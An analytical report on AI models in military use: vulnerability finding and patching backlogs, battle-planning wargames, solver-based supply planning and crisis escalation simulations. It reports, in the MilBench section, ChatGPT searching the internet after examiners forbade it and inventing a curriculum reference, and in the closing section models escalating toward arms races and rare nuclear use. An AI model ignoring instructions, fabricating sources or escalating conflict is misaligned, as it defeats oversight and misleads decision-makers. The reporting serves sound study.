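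The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic's 94.2% includes real flaws that maintainers already knew about or do not plan to fix. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the flaws flagged at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company taught the model about its systems.

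VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws, and it doubts that the danger is as great as Anthropic suggested. The low count is weak evidence for this view, because early repairs would also keep the count low.

### How a backlog grows

On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers repaired about 23. Reported flaws without a known repair rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The true backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong and maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. Some maintainers have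 asked Anthropic to slow down.

Suppose a navy's models find 100 real flaws a week and its engineers can repair 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week. If the engineers repair flaws in the order they were found, one found in week 26 waits 39 weeks, and one found in week 52 waits 78 weeks. The table compares this with two cases in which models start to write and test repairs after week 26.

| Week | Unrepaired flaws without model help | With model help, 160 repairs installed a week | With model help, 60 repairs installed a week |
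|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 780 | 780 | 780 |
| 26 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 39 | 2,340 | 780 | 2,080 |
| 52 | 3,120 | 0 | 2,600 |

In the third column, engineers only have to review the models' repairs, and the backlog is gone within six months. In the last column, the models write repairs just as quickly, but the navy can install only 60 a week because its ships are at sea or its crews cannot spare the equipment. The backlog keeps growing, and hundreds of finished repairs sit unused. If the enemy gets a copy of one of these repairs, it can work out where the flaw is.

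The engineers would start with the worst flaws, and if only 10 of the 100 are critical, they could fix those within days. Leaving the minor ones for later is less safe than it used to be. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September that attackers with AI can chain together flaws that look insignificant.

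These flaws were in the navy's software before it searched, many perhaps for years, but they become more dangerous because an enemy with a similar model can find them too. Different searchers seem to find the same flaws. The duplicates in Anthropic's list rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, and VulnCheck thinks other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Some of the duplicates could also be repeats within Anthropic's own findings.

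The example assumes that the models keep finding 100 flaws a week. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so the backlog should eventually shrink if new code is cleaner. Anthropic expects software to become much safer after a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly. A government planning for war has to consider that the war might start during that period.

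### Models that write repairs

The clearest public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis, calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers hid 70 artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows the teams found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152 in computing and model use.

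DARPA first announced success rates in the final of 86% for finding flaws and 68% for repairing them, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Those rates fit a total of 63 flaws. Out of a total of 70, the rates were 77% and 61%, so the improvement was large but somewhat smaller than announced.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java software and 6 in C software, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The teams produced 11 repairs for real flaws, all in Java. This is discouraging for armed forces, because much of the software inside radars, radios and vehicles is written in C or similar languages. The models have improved a lot since then. By March 2026, finalists working for bonus payments had found 83 flaws in important open-source software, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

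In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that searches a company's code and suggests fixes, customers used it to repair more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November. Anthropic says these repairs went faster because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

### What is known about military networks

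No American or allied force has published trial results as detailed as the British government's. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American systems, was using Mythos Preview by April 2026. OODA Loop's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic’s Mythos to patch cyber gaps* reports that the Pentagon also used the model to find and repair security flaws across the government while removing Anthropic's other products. Neither the NSA nor the Pentagon has said how many flaws it found or fixed.

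Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* carried a more modest account from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that the model had found some flaws within hours during a test but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. No agency has confirmed Warner's account.

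In April, the U.S. Army's cyber command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people who build AI agents to defend networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents first train on an isolated network and then work on the Army's real one, where people check what they do. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of the agents had "strayed". He did not say how many intruders they had caught or how many false alarms they had raised.

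Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, is meant to respond to attacks too fast for human analysts. The Army's requirements include a switch that stops pending actions within seconds, a way to undo an agent's changes and a record of everything it does (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*). Army officials also worry about the cost of tokens and about enemies taking over the agents. More than 100 companies applied. In October the Army picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*), so results are unlikely for some time.

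### Why armed forces repair slowly

In May, a senior Pentagon official said that repairing software "at human speed, in weeks to days" would no longer be acceptable, and that models might do it in "minutes to seconds" (Breaking Defense, 2026). A model may well be able to write a repair that quickly, but getting the repair into military equipment is harder.

Stanton said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. The industrial controls that bases depend on for power and water are among the most exposed equipment, and Lawfare reports that they are often the same vulnerable devices that civilians use. Its writers repeatedly heard that the supposed isolation of such devices from the internet is "a myth". The devices may connect to a contractor's network or have some other outside connection.

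Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026) describes a long-standing rule that certain systems must always be available, so nobody can take them down for repair. American officials now find the rule harder to defend, but a hasty repair can be as harmful as an attack. Stanton gave the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio stops working because an agent has changed a network setting. He suggested trying changes first on a digital twin, a detailed software copy of the real system. This would help only as far as the copy is accurate, and old equipment is often poorly documented.

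The military also has to approve changed software before using it. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army's approval process for commercial software often takes months. Project Gatekeeper, which the Army launched in October, is meant to test suppliers' code almost immediately, and the Army plans to add frontier models to it. Weapons software is harder to approve because, even after a security check finds no obvious flaws in a missile's new software, engineers may still need to test whether the missile flies correctly. Some of those tests require ranges, aircraft and expensive ammunition. If they take three months, a model that cuts the time to write a software fix from two weeks to an hour shortens the whole process by only about 13%.

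Suppliers often own the code, so a navy may have no right to change the software in a radar, or no source code for a model to read. It can report a flaw but must then wait for the manufacturer to fix it, much as Anthropic waits for open-source maintainers. Just Security adds that new weapons may rely on software whose developers the military cannot see or influence. A military could require faster repairs and access to source code in future contracts, but that would do little for equipment it already has.

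When a repair has to wait, defenders can still disconnect the system, watch it more closely or restrict who may use it. These measures do not require new weapons tests or the supplier's permission, and models could help choose among them. But the measures usually make the system less convenient or useful, which a commander may accept in peacetime but not during a battle.

### Early access for defenders

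Glasswing rests on the idea that defenders should get a strong model before attackers do. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved security users less restricted models. In May, its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a specialised model. Early partners used it to test attacks on infrastructure and confirm serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*. Anthropic has a public count of flaws found, confirmed and repaired in open-source software, but a similar count for OpenAI's programme is hard to find.

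Critics object that any head start for defenders is short. Anthropic expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and The Next Web describes Chinese developers as months behind and closing the gap. In hacking, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months. In the almost seven months from the start of Glasswing to early November, maintainers repaired one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, though many of the reports were recent. A military that has to retest its weapons would probably not repair flaws any faster.

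The lead in finding flaws may be even shorter, since the British teams found that models near the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones. The newest models have a clearer advantage in completing a whole attack. Defenders also have to repeat the search with each new generation of models. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

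A few months can still help defenders if they repair the right flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the American government should help companies decide what to repair first and that every organisation should strengthen its defences within months. A military could start with the networks it would need in the first days of a war, and disconnect what it cannot repair in time.

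Who gets access to the models also matters. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA had Mythos Preview but that CISA, the agency responsible for protecting civilian infrastructure, did not. In June, the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, which surprised Britain, Australia and other close allies. In a war with China, American forces in the Pacific would rely on civilian ports and allied bases, so China could look for flaws in those networks instead of in American military ones.

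Early access to models can also support attacks. The Next Web cites reports that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, which the agency could use against networks in China and Iran. If the NSA finds a flaw in open-source software that both American and Chinese forces use, it must either have the flaw repaired, which protects both sides, or keep it secret for an attack. Secrecy becomes riskier as Chinese models improve, because the PLA is more likely to find the same flaw and use it first.

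## Experiments in battle planning and logistics

Nobody can fully test a battle plan without fighting the battle, so researchers ask experts to judge a model's plans, or they run the plans in a simulation. These methods can show whether a model saves planning staff time and avoids obvious mistakes, but they give only weak evidence of how its plans would fare against a capable enemy. Supply plans are easier to check, because researchers can calculate whether a plan stays within the available stocks, trucks and roads.

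### From a mission to a course of action

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps. The staff works out what the mission requires, drafts several courses of action, tests them against the enemy's likely responses and recommends one to the commander. Meanwhile, intelligence officers study the terrain and predict what the enemy will do, and if their prediction is wrong, every course of action built on it may fail.

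Suppose a brigade is ordered to take a river crossing by dawn, and its staff are comparing a direct attack on the bridge with a crossing upstream. A language model could extract the tasks and deadlines from the order, draft both options, play the enemy in a quick war game and write the orders for the option the commander chose. Park and colleagues, who include researchers from South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency, propose a system in which a language model interprets the operational plan and other AI combines maps, images and reports. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report any tests of it. They note that few public evaluations cover systems for the whole process.

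### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has published some of the most specific comparisons of people and machines at this work. In its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, software teams have about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, and air battle managers try them in a simulation. In May 2026, the Air Force linked several tools in a larger experiment called MASH.

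| Experiment | Task | People without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options workable | Under a minute, with 97% workable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying objects, matching weapons and drafting courses of action | One assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time |

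Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers took part in the DASH 2 wargame. To match a weapon to a target, a battle manager may need a missile on one aircraft, a sensor on another and a data link between them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the scenario also included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, which many of the airmen knew little about. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

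Not all of those solutions would have worked. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people, but a general on the project told reporters that the faster options weren't necessarily workable. He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day (The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

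Having many options doesn't protect a staff from this sort of mistake, because a program that ignores clouds ignores them in every option. The top three could then all fail for the same reason, whereas if each had an independent 30% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Checking every option is also impractical, because 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about 300 per problem, which would take an officer five hours at one minute each.

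The speed figures also vary. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold advantage per option from the general's numbers, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the machines were sixteen times faster. Ohlund did not explain his figure, which might include the time people spent using the tool. For DASH 1, earlier in 2025, the Air Force announced a sevenfold gain in speed with no increase in errors.

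### How to read the 97% result

DASH 3 was closer to real planning. American, British and Canadian personnel had an hour to solve problems that included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base and protecting a Navy ship that had lost power. The best tool's options were workable 97% of the time, twice the human rate.

Several features of the experiment helped the machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately stressed the human planners and gave them problems outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same background documents, about 20 pages long, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and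 reworded the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that "the computer does not forget", whereas the human planners often forgot details under pressure.

The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% is a typical human result. When several tools compete, luck will slightly inflate the winner's score. Neither Breaking Defense nor the Air Force's own account, Henley (2026), *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports how many options the judges graded or whether they knew who had produced each one. A fairer test would compare the best tool with an experienced staff from all the services, with both working from equally well-prepared data.

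The result is still useful because American officers in a war with China would often face problems they had not trained for, using other services' weapons. A tool that stores every missile's range would help them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's plans "80% solutions" that gave the team a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

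MASH combined three of the steps. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that different companies built the tools and an Air Force program passed data between them. The figure of five or six assignments comes from one captain, who compared his team's performance with the tool to its performance without it a week earlier, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported on the experiment.

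### Whether the tools were language models

The Air Force has not identified the companies in DASH 2 and DASH 3 or explained which methods they used. Ohlund mentioned the risk that language models unfamiliar with military terms will hallucinate, which implies that at least some DASH 3 tools used language models. His team observed no hallucinations. Nothing published shows whether the tool that scored 97% was a language model.

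As with the Xi'an team's 10,000 scenarios, the speed of the DASH 2 tools suggests that ordinary software did most of the processing. A language model may have read the incoming orders or explained the rankings. The DASH results are therefore good evidence that software can help with planning, but weak evidence about reasoning models.

Other planning systems work without language models. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a method that simulates ground combat from many starting arrangements and keeps searching for better ones. It concludes that commanders could use such software for advice during a battle as well as before it, at least in some situations.

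*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a U.S. Army Cyber Institute prototype for much smaller fights. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers attacks a squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village, and the software learns by trial and error which movements earn the most points. Corbett wants the software to produce a result within six hours on a computer that costs $4,000 to $5,000, so that a junior leader could use it without a link to a data centre. The prototype is at an early stage and doesn't simulate drones, artillery or scouts.

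Its scoring shows how much the designers' choice of rewards matters. The software gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. If each side has ten soldiers, destroying the enemy while losing nine of its own still earns the software about 5 points, while running out of time without a fight earns almost nothing. Few commanders would accept such losses for a village. A language model could help by turning a commander's written intent into a better set of rewards, though it could also get the intent wrong.

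### Thunderforge

The Pentagon's Thunderforge project is meant for much larger plans and definitely uses language models. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, hired Scale AI in March 2025 to build a prototype. The prototype is meant to test battle scenarios, anticipate threats and allocate resources, among other things. Microsoft and the arms maker Anduril are partners, and the first users are the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe (Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025)).

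Thunderforge's agents criticise human plans and help write new ones. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, describes several agents that examine a plan from the viewpoint of different kinds of warfare and look for weaknesses the staff has missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. Criticising plans is a relatively safe role for a model that makes mistakes, because the staff loses only the time it takes to dismiss a false alarm. The danger is that automation bias could lead officers to miss whatever the agents miss.

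An advertisement for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises a 36% cut in planning time and results from Thunderforge. The figure comes from the company selling the product and, even if accurate, doesn't measure the quality of the plans. The cut is also far smaller than the gains in DASH. That difference is plausible because a theatre command spends much of its planning time on meetings, approvals and negotiations with allies.

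The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for experiments with agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). Days later, the Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets commanders direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. The paper argues that language-model agents may be the only practical way to do this. They are an obvious choice for interpreting the commander's words, but other software could plan the routes.

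### An oral examination for models

The U.S. Army War College educates senior officers, who must pass an oral examination on strategy. For a project called MilBench, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton gave four models a version of this examination in February and March 2026 (*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, 2026). Three panels of teachers questioned the models through the models' voice modes, using questions from that year's real examination and adding others as they went. The models did not receive the course materials.

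| Model | Average on a scale up to 4.33 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 | A |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 | B+ |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 | B+ |

All four models passed every time. Six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students, and comments ranged from "barely passing" to "among the best students I've seen in five years". Boyce and colleagues found that Claude's lead was statistically significant. However, their test seems to treat 57 category grades as separate evidence, although the grades came from only eight examiners, who often graded the same performance in three categories. Claude probably did do best, since every panel gave it the top grades, but the statistics overstate how certain the result is.

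The examiners knew they were questioning machines, which may have made them more generous or harsher. Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts. The sessions lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, and Gemini's voice became garbled partway through, which may have lowered its grades for reasons unrelated to strategy. Voice conversation also leaves a model little time for the long reasoning that helps it most with difficult problems.

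Some of the mistakes would matter in a headquarters. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as the current one, searched the internet after the examiners had told it not to, and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused an Army concept with the one that applies to all the services. An officer who used a model to fill gaps in their own knowledge might not catch these mistakes.

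MilBench tested models that were current in early 2026, and several newer generations have come out since. The newer models would probably make fewer factual errors, but repeating the examination would show little about whether they plan better. Nearly all the grades in the first round were already high, which leaves little room to distinguish good planners from very good ones.

### Working out what the enemy is doing

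Working out what is happening in a war is different from answering questions about strategy. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy has moved bridging equipment north and that its radios in the south have gone quiet. The enemy may be preparing to attack in the north, or it may want the commander to think so while its southern forces wait in silence. Choosing the explanation that best fits such incomplete evidence is called abductive reasoning.

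A companion study based on war games, by Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*, found that commercial models are bad at this. Boyce and colleagues summarise the finding as a failure at abductive reasoning and an inability to reproduce "the art of command", and say that MilBench supports it. The support is fairly indirect. MilBench's oral examination asked models to explain and defend ideas, and their repetitive answers and shallow arguments give reason to doubt their judgement. But it did not test whether they could work out what a hidden enemy was doing from contradictory reports. Both MilBench and the war-game study appeared before the newest models.

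Two academic projects used real wars with names and places disguised. One of them, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), gave ten battles to both models and officers and compared their analyses with what actually happened. The models could not identify any of the battles when asked, so they were probably not just remembering the outcomes. The paper concludes that models can offer valuable support but that it is too early for them to command. It also describes COA-GPT, an earlier system that drafted courses of action in the computer game StarCraft II. COA-GPT beat software trained by trial and error and came close to expert players, but its designers still considered human oversight necessary.

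*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, scoring the quality of each decision from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 where the two sides were fairly evenly matched and 0.76 where one was more than three times as strong. The other models showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that the models do better at conventional wars between states because their training data contains so much about them. The higher scores may therefore not carry over to a war between China and the United States, which would involve weapons and methods with no such history.

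Three language models graded the answers, using checklists written by experts in military law. All three were also among the models tested, so the scores may be biased towards answers that resembled their own. Li and colleagues also found that having models reason step by step before answering strongly reduced accidental violations of the laws of war. This is one of the few military results that concern reasoning directly.

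### Why supply planning needs a solver

A division's supply staff may have to divide fuel, shells and spare parts among dozens of units with a limited number of trucks. A language model can write a convincing plan that sends out more fuel than a depot holds. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) identifies this sort of weakness in Donovan, a system the U.S. Army has considered for planning, which lacked computational and geospatial reasoning.

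Newer models are much better at arithmetic, but a large supply problem is still better suited to an optimisation program, or solver. The solver needs the quantities the staff can choose, the limits they must respect and a measure to minimise. It then finds the plan with the lowest value of that measure within the limits, and for many common types of problem it can prove that no better plan exists. The solver can't read an order such as "keep the forward battalions supplied and stay off the coast road after dark", but a language model can translate the order into numbers for it.

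Dividing the work this way makes mistakes easier to find, because staff can check a short list of limits more quickly than a plan with thousands of deliveries. The solver will also report when no plan can satisfy all the limits, and the model can then prompt staff to choose which requirement to relax. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when results can be checked quickly, so reasoning models should be more reliable at supply planning than at predicting an enemy's next move.

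### Two depots, three units and one road

A small example shows what each part contributes. Two depots hold 60 and 50 truckloads of ammunition. Units A, B and C need 40, 30 and 30. The table gives the truck-hours needed to deliver one truckload by each route.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Depot 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The language model reads the stock reports and the commander's order and writes the problem in a form the solver can use. If x1A is the number of truckloads that go from Depot 1 to Unit A, and so on, the solver has to minimise

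2·x1A + 2·x1B + 5·x1C + 6·x2A + 4·x2B + 2·x2C

while the three deliveries from Depot 1 add up to no more than 60, those from Depot 2 add up to no more than 50, each unit receives at least what it needs and no delivery is negative.

The plan that uses the least truck time takes 220 truck-hours. Depot 1 sends 40 truckloads to A and its remaining 20 to B, and Depot 2 sends 10 to B and 30 to C. But according to an intelligence report, the enemy may cut the road from Depot 1 to B. If that happens after the trucks leave, B gets only 10 of the 30 truckloads it needs. Depot 2 could send its last 10 in an emergency, but B would still be 10 short.

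To protect B, the model adds the limit x1B = 0 and runs the solver again. Depot 2 now supplies all 30 of B's truckloads and has only 20 left for C, so Depot 1 sends the other 10 to C by a long route. This plan takes 290 truck-hours, about a third more than the minimum, but every unit gets what it needs even if the enemy cuts the road.

Whether the safer plan is worth the extra 70 truck-hours depends on how likely the cut is and how badly B needs the ammunition. If the commander would spend 35 truck-hours to save one truckload, the safer plan is better once the chance of a cut is above 10%. If the commander would spend only 7, the chance has to be above 50%. The solver can compare the plans once it has both numbers, but a commander has to decide how many truck-hours a truckload is worth.

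The analysis so far has treated enemy attacks as random. A peer enemy would choose which road to cut, and might notice that all of B's ammunition now comes from Depot 2. The next table adds a third plan, which uses all the spare stock and sends B 20 truckloads from each depot.

| Plan | Truck-hours | Shortage at B if the enemy cuts the road from Depot 1 | Shortage at B if the enemy cuts the road from Depot 2 |
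|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 220 | 20 | 10 |
| Avoids the road from Depot 1 | 290 | 0 | 30 |
| Uses both roads and all spare stock | 260 | 10 | 10 |

The second plan survives the expected road cut but is the worst of the three if the enemy cuts the other road. The third plan costs less and never leaves B more than 10 short, but it empties both depots. A model that used only the intelligence report would set up the wrong problem, one that covers only the expected cut, and the solver would correctly return the second plan. A good planning assistant would check which roads the enemy could reach.

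### Where the formulation goes wrong

The same kind of error occurred in DASH. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted it, said some tools made inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not given them variables for the weather, which people consider automatically (DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*). A language model trained on thousands of accounts of military operations might detect that the weather is missing and prompt staff for it. That could help a supply staff more than faster arithmetic would.

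Researchers can test this ability by giving a model written problems with known best answers and counting how often its formulation leads the solver to the right one. Textbook problems state every limit clearly, but real orders leave out what the writer assumes everyone knows. A more realistic test would be to mention a weak bridge once, in a week-old engineering report, and check whether the model's plan keeps heavy trucks off it.

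### Transport and repair

DASH 3 included some transport planning, with one problem requiring planners to find other airfields within reach for aircraft that could no longer use their home base. Ohlund said the tools accounted for fuel, time limits and routes. Moving aircraft quickly between bases is central to American plans for a war in the Pacific, where Chinese missiles could damage the main airfields on the first day. But the published 97% covers all the problems together, so the score for the airfield problem could be higher or lower. The organisers also added the effects of weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

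A squadron that moves to a small island needs fuel, weapons, mechanics and spare parts, which ships or other aircraft have to bring. A staff could use a language model to list these needs from old plans and maintenance records, then give the list to a solver. Mistakes would often come from the records. If a database shows 200 missiles at an airfield that used half of them yesterday, the solver may assign aircraft to collect missiles that aren't there.

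In August 2025, the U.S. Army was exploring language models to help with repairs to the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light troop carrier, and had uploaded about 1,000 hours of video, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. Such an assistant could matter in a peer war, where units would be scattered, specialists would be scarce, and a broken vehicle on its way to a repair shop would be an easy target for drones. Crews who could fix more faults themselves would make fewer of these trips.

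The Army could measure the benefit fairly easily by giving two groups of crews the same faults to repair, one with the assistant and one with only the manual. It could then compare how long the repairs take, how many unnecessary parts each group orders and how many vehicles break down again within a month. Such a trial would be cheaper and easier to interpret than a planning war game, because testers can check directly whether a repaired engine runs.

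### False reports and lost connections

Companies in DASH worked with clean, unclassified data, and nobody tried to deceive them. Li and colleagues did test models with unreliable information. In some runs they removed between 20% and 80% of the information in a scenario, and in others they replaced the same shares of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. They concluded that degraded information severely harms the models' tactical decisions.

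Human officers would also do worse with so many false reports, so the fall doesn't show that people cope better. The contradictions were also scattered at random, whereas a real enemy would make its false reports agree with each other. It might put dummy tanks in a forest, add fake radio traffic and let a soldier be captured with a matching map. A model that looks for contradictions could do well in the test and still be fooled by this, because the only report that contradicts the others may be the true one.

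False data could do as much harm in logistics. An intruder who changed a few stock figures could make a solver send trucks to an empty depot, and the plan would still look sensible to the staff. Spot checks by telephone would catch some of these changes if the phone lines were still working.

Jamming also cuts headquarters off from distant data centres. In *WARBENCH*, three small models that ran on a gaming laptop scored only 0.17 to 0.22 and took about half a minute for each decision. Compressing one of them, Phi-3 Mini, to use less memory cut its time from 28.5 to 18.4 seconds but lowered its score from 0.22 to 0.12. A headquarters with its own server could run a much larger open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored between 0.60 and 0.88 in the same test, depending on the balance of forces. Losing the link would therefore hurt a platoon with a laptop far more than a division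 with a server, though the server would need power and would be harder to hide.

*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, 2026) describes Brazilian research, funded by the country's air force, on models that work without a connection. Supply planning may be easier to protect than battle planning, because an ordinary laptop can run a solver on a problem of moderate size. A staff that loses its language model could still change the solver's limits by hand, if someone still knows how.

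### An enemy who learns the planner's habits

A planner that always gives the same answer is easy to predict. When two War College panels asked Claude the same question, its opening answers were nearly identical. ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory and Gemini to defence management. Consistency is useful in routine work, but an enemy who has seen several of a planner's operations may be able to guess the next one. If the planner uses an open-weight model, the enemy can download it, describe the likely situation and read the answer. If the model plans only a few steps ahead, the enemy could perhaps set traps for it.

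The staff can make its plans harder to predict by choosing at random between options that are almost equally good. In the supply example, alternating unpredictably between routes would force the enemy to guess which road to cut. But the staff sometimes has to use the slightly worse plan, and units may find it hard to prepare when deliveries follow no pattern. Random choice also doesn't help if the enemy can read the staff's messages.

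The Air Force has started moving towards this kind of test. In a later DASH experiment, officers worked on ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and the rules of engagement changed as they worked. Ohlund said the experiment "focused on game theory", the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and that future experiments would too. Henley's account for the Air Force, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures. A harder version would let one opposing team study the tool's last ten plans before the game, then compare its success with that of a team that had not seen them.

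## Models as decision-makers in simulated crises

In a simulated crisis, a model has to act as a national leader while an opponent makes its own moves, whereas the War College examination tested what models could explain to a panel of teachers. Researchers run these simulations mainly to learn whether models escalate, that is, raise the level of threat or violence.

### Early studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

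Lamparth and colleagues (2024) presented a simulated crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts. Payne (2026) reports in *AI Arms and Influence* that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

Those models were much weaker than today's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Reasoning before answering was therefore not enough to prevent escalation.

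### Payne's nuclear tournament

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the results of a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 matches and 329 turns.

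Every turn had three stages. The model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides acted at the same time.

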